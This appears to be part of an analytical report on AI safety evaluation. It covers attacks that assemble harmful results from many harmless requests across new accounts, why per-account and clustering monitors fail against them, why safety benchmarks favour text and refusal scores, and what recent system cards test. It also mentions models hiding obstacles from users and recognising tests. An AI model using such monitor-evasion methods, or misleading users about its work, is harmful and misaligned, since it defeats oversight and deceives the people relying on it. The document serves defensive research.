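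The provider can be stricter with new accounts without affecting many honest users if most honest requests for these pieces come from established accounts. But if honest users also arrive through new accounts, the provider has to treat them and the attackers alike.

For that less favourable case, Sun and colleagues derived the best possible trade-off for an attacker who makes one attempt:

*attack success* = 1 − *B* / *D*,

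where *B* is the average number of honest requests that the provider blocks and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The provider has to withhold only one necessary piece of each task, so *D* can be much smaller than the number of honest requests.

One example has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. Stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%. If the provider will block no more than 1% of honest requests, *B* is 3.65, and about 96% of attacks succeed. Attackers who can retry after a refusal succeed more often, and their success rate approaches 100% with enough attempts.

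Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including an adaptation of the clustering monitor. They allowed each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. This was true even of a policy that had exact information about what each request would provide.

These results are consistent with the clustering monitor's success in its original tests. That monitor disturbed more honest users, and the harmless traffic in those tests was less similar to the attacks. Sun and colleagues also assumed that an attacker can get a new identity without spending time or money. In practice, opening accounts takes both, and as Brown and colleagues noted in 2025, switching accounts frequently may itself look unusual.

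### The privacy cost of linking conversations

These findings give providers a reason to link accounts more reliably. Isak and Dressman suggest studying whether payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses could do this. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that providers could use identity checks like those banks must carry out. Such measures would make it harder to create thousands of accounts, but they would apply to every user. People who ask about an illness, a debt or a violent partner might have to do so under a verified name, and those without suitable documents might lose access.

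Linking can also connect the wrong people. Everyone in a university or hospital may share an IP address, so a provider that treats the address as one user could combine the requests of hundreds of strangers. Their unrelated requests might then look like parts of one plan.

The three defences keep different amounts of information. The history for each user contains up to 30 complete requests. Clustering gives the same model conversations from different people, and it has to score and convert every conversation before it can find the few that matter. Converting the text to lists of numbers doesn't make it safe, since Lermen and colleagues used similar lists to match anonymous accounts to real names. Magnet can store just a few bits per user, but those bits amount to an accusation, and a leaked record that someone holds four of the five components of an attack could do more damage than the conversations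 behind it. Someone with such a record would benefit from the right to challenge damaging inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose.

Deleting records sooner would reduce these risks, but an attacker could wait until the earlier records were gone. A provider could instead link conversations only when they involve a few severe harms, such as attacks on computer networks. It would still have to check every conversation for those harms, but it could discard the result when it found none.

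The hospital has an easier solution because it knows which secret it wants to protect. It can stop telling visitors which ward a patient is on, and then it does not need a file on who has asked, though relatives would have to ask at the desk. A general-purpose AI service can rarely withhold a piece of information with so little inconvenience, because it has many more secrets to protect and far more people have honest reasons to ask.

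## How measurement and incentives direct safety work to visible outputs

To stop someone assembling a harmful result from harmless answers, a provider has to watch accounts over time, which is much harder than checking whether a single answer contains a refusal. This difference may help explain why designers so often check the visible output first. Four causes are plausible: text is cheap to label, refusals are easy to score, customers and courts see text before anything else, and nobody can test a channel that is missing from their list. The evidence is best for the ease of scoring refusals, while the role of customers and courts is largely conjecture.

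### What 210 safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *Mind the GAP* cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks as evidence that the overwhelming majority examine text. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) conducted that survey, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by searching papers from major AI conferences and a preprint library for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming". They recorded each benchmark's features until further batches showed no new patterns. They say their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

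| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Covers only known risks, with predefined triggers | 81% |
| Scores mainly by pass or fail | 79% |
| Tests a single question and answer | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 34% |

The current version of the survey does not record whether a benchmark examines text or tool calls, so it cannot confirm the claim in *Mind the GAP*. Its sample includes tests of image recognition and a few tests of agents, such as AgentDojo. The most relevant finding is that 68% of the benchmarks test a single exchange. Such tests cannot follow an agent through a series of calls or detect harm spread over many answers.

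Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by whether safety researchers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it. They found 170 benchmarks for risks that are recognised and understood, and 33 for risks that are recognised but poorly understood. Only five covered risks that another field understands but safety testing overlooks, and two looked for risks nobody had foreseen.

Under this classification, timing leaks would probably belong with the five. Computer scientists had described them decades before anyone streamed a chatbot's answers. Nobody can test an unlisted channel, but a list already existed in a neighbouring field. Better communication between fields would help, but it would not produce a complete list. Lampson doubted that one was possible even for a moderately complex system.

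### The cost of labelling and scoring

Convenience influences what benchmarks contain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and others of 445 AI benchmarks, 27% of which included test material chosen because it was easy to obtain. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show that safety researchers choose text for this reason.

Text can also be hard to label. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had built a mental-health benchmark and needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Judging whether advice is harmful can therefore take as much expertise as judging a tool call.

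Cartagena and Teixeira believe that safety training works less well on tool calls because human raters mainly judge text. They doubt that raters could evaluate tool calls on a large scale, since each field requires its own experts. But their benchmark scores tool calls automatically and was cheap to run. Most of the work was building the imitation tools, writing rules for each field and checking those rules with 779 automated tests, so the main extra work in testing actions may be preparation. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the same rules could supply the reward when developers train models on tool calls.

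Refusals are much easier to score. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) used 166 internally written prompts in 32 categories and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. Even a list of phrases can be enough to score them. The list in *Mind the GAP* agreed with a model's judgement of text safety 97.1% of the time.

Some scores that appear to measure safety in general may mostly measure refusal. HELM Safety, for example, averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) proposes the tendency to decline harmful requests as a strong candidate for what such scores measure. This is a hypothesis, and HELM Safety's developers do not describe their score that way.

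### Refusal rates and harm

How well a refusal rate indicates harm can depend on the test. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with scientific agents built on them. The refusal rate was a good guide to harm in one test, which used an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a harmful request. Connecting GPT-5.5 to an agent called ChemToolAgent reduced refusals from 80% to 6% and raised the share of successful attacks from 2% to 60%.

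In another test, the researchers made harmful requests directly to GPT-6-Luna, which explicitly refused 46.0% of them and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. With DrugAgent, an agent built on this model, explicit refusals fell to 8.7%, and harmful answers also fell slightly, to 1.3%.

The importance of a refusal rate also depends on how often people make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues estimate exposure as

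(1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. Estimated exposure is therefore about 0.001% of all requests for self-harm and 1.15% for sexual content, a thousandfold difference that the refusal rates alone do not show. (The paper's main table swaps the figures for sexual content and violence, so these come from its appendix.) The estimate does not measure severity, and a rare answer about self-harm may do far more damage than a common one about another topic.

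A clear score makes a problem easier to fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the change restored a second layer of protection.

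By comparison, the four companies that fixed the traffic leak described in Whisper Leak took about two to four months after the researchers began notifying providers, and other providers never acted. This does not prove that companies fix refusals faster than leaks, because the refusal case concerned a model that OpenAI was about to release, while fixing the leak required changes to services already in use.

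### Who sees the results

Customers can read a chatbot's answers without special tools, but few can inspect its tool calls or network traffic. A company therefore has a commercial reason to make those answers look safe. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, benchmark scores influence model documentation and purchasing guidelines, although people rarely check what the scores measure. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, and that a good score mainly lets them say their product is fine.

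These observations support the view that public scores matter to companies, but not that companies choose text because of the audience. The interviews also provide some contrary evidence. Participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' products. They relied on user logs and feedback, and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Published benchmarks may therefore understate how much companies observe. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media are not enough to establish how common this is, and companies rarely disclose their internal tests.

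Fear of lawsuits may give companies a reason to check text first, because a lawyer can easily show a judge a transcript and a jury can understand it. But the idea that this fear determines what developers test is conjecture.

### Rewarding the measured task

Incentives can divert effort from unmeasured work even when everyone involved knows that the work matters. In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom analysed an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. If the tasks compete for the employee's time or attention, a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

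Suppose a safety team has ten days to divide between testing text and testing tool calls. If *t* days on text produce a benefit of √*t*, and *u* days on tool calls produce √*u*, each additional day on a task adds less benefit than the one before. A team that values both equally spends five days on each, for a total benefit of 2√5, or about 4.47.

Now suppose the company pays a bonus that makes results on text count double for the team. The team maximises 2√*t* + √*u*, so it spends eight days on text and two on tool calls. The company's total benefit is √8 + √2, or about 4.24, which is less than it would get without the bonus. If text counts triple, the team spends nine days on text and one on tool calls, and the benefit falls to 4.

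A bonus can also lead people to work harder overall, which may outweigh the loss. If it does not, the employer can reduce the bonus, or give the two tasks to different people so that time spent on one is not taken from the other. An AI company could have a separate team test tool calls and judge that team on that work alone.

The argument applies to AI developers only if they reward safety teams more for results on text, and companies publish little about how they reward staff. The model explains how such a policy could backfire, but it is not evidence that any company has adopted one.

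### Optimising an incomplete objective

A similar problem arises when an AI system pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective based on only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The person prefers more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources, and none can fall below its minimum.

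Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The person's total benefit is the sum of the values. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and maximises only the first two. The table shows one possible path, where the system raises those two equally and uses all the resources.

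| First two attributes, each | Last two attributes, each | Sum the machine maximises | Person's total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, both the machine's score and the person's benefit rise. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the person's benefit reaches its maximum, a total of 20. The machine continues because it can still raise its own score, and it ends near (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The person's total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the machine's score has risen at every step.

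Under the theorem, the final state can still be better than the first. If the system had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its resources unused, the total would have risen from 4 to 14.1. An incomplete objective may therefore be much better than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove separately that, under certain conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attributes missing from the objective can fall far enough.

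One possible remedy is to limit how much the machine may change the attributes that its objective leaves out. Another is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals as conditions change. In the example, someone who noticed that the last two values were falling could tell the machine to raise them instead.

Safety researchers could similarly revise their tests as developers learn to pass them, but the interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that this is uncommon for published benchmarks. Only one of the five benchmark developers regularly updated a benchmark. The others had no plans to do so, citing the time and cost or a lack of incentive. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost motivation because they didn't know whether anyone used it.

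### When the incomplete-objective model applies

The theorem can explain a neglected channel only if something is optimising the visible output and the channel competes with that output for a limited resource. Speculative decoding fits these conditions reasonably well. Providers want faster answers, and hiding the revealing groups of tokens would use bandwidth or time they would rather save, so the pressure for speed made an existing leak harder to close.

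The theorem does not explain channels that nobody considered and no optimisation process affected, such as the disk quota in Millen's kernel.

Most of the evidence suggests that training a model to produce safe text does not make its actions less safe, so the two probably do not compete for a fixed resource. Refusals learned in text partly carry over to tool calls, and preference training left covert dialect bias roughly unchanged. In these cases, the unmeasured behaviour improved less than the measured behaviour or did not improve at all, which is a reason to test it directly.

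Later development could still work against safety training. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks quickly, for example, may encourage it to make more calls, including forbidden ones. Whether this outweighs the benefit of safety training depends on the agent, so a developer would have to measure its actions before and after training.

### Why text is a reasonable place to start

Text can cause serious harm without a tool call. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. Starting from a survey-based estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers had asked generative AI for mental-health advice, they calculated that ChatGPT gives teenagers around 100,000 replies a month about non-suicidal self-injury that lack enough empathy or understanding. The figure depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask and which service they use, and it does not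 count actual injuries. Given this potential for harm, a developer might reasonably care more about the words of an answer than the size of its network packets.

The same test shows why a widely used product can deserve attention first. In situations involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases, but Yu and colleagues estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

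Early chatbots also produced little besides text, so developers had good reason to check it first. Even with agents, reading the text catches many failures, as the GAP results showed.

This argument supports starting safety work with text, but not limiting it to text. It weakens as agents become able to spend money or change records, because a company cannot undo every such action after reading a transcript. Developers should also consider who might be harmed. A hospital whose patients are at risk from an eavesdropper may reasonably prioritize fixing traffic leaks over preventing mildly offensive answers.

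### What recent system cards cover

In a system card, a developer describes a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that at least one developer now tests more than text. The table groups some of the card's sections by what they mainly examine.

| Behaviour or channel | Sections of the card |
|---|---|
| Text of answers | Safe completions; jailbreaks; health; hallucinations |
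| Actions by agents | Agentic safe completions; respecting warnings; behaviour in realistic work environments |
| Hidden instructions in outside text | Prompt injection |
| Whether the model misleads users about its work | Coding deception; broken search tool |
| Contact with other agents | Unintended agent-to-agent communication |
| Written reasoning before an answer | Monitorability |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when acting as an agent, handles harmful requests, including those for help with fraud or planning violence, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later clarification to the system card, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. One reason it gave was evidence that models may recognise when they are being tested.

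OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes agentic requests, prompt injection and respect for warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception" on models that fail to tell the user about an obstacle to their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file. A test of actions alone would have missed this failure in the text.

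Anthropic also tests actions, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes safety tests for agents that write code or operate a computer. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable has additional protections that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a refusal rate for the underlying model would not describe both products.

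Some channels get less coverage in these documents. No heading in the GPT-6 Astra card's sections on safety, robustness, alignment or monitorability mentions packet sizes, shared caches or answers combined across accounts. The card's section on communication between agents concerns unintended contact, while AgentLeak found private data in messages that agents sent as part of their assigned work.

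OpenAI may still address channels that the system card's headings omit. A system card mainly describes a model, while packet sizes and caches depend on the service that delivers the model's answers. OpenAI had already changed its streaming in 2025 to hide token lengths. But a customer who reads only the system card may not learn which of these channels the company has tested, or whether its protections extend to applications that other companies build.

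The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also goes beyond checking text. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for tests of four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers should test a model with tools and scaffolding similar to those it will have in use, so a company that followed the code could not rely on chat refusals alone to assess whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack.

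The code organises these tests by risk and leaves much of the choice of channels to developers. Its four main risks do not include an eavesdropper learning what one patient asked a chatbot. However, developers must also look for other large-scale risks, and privacy law applies separately. A simple addition would be to state which channels each test covered and which it left out. Yu and colleagues recommend a similar statement for benchmarks, which would disclose, for example, that a benchmark did not include tool use or multiple agents. They rate this among their least demanding recommendations because it requires no new experiment.
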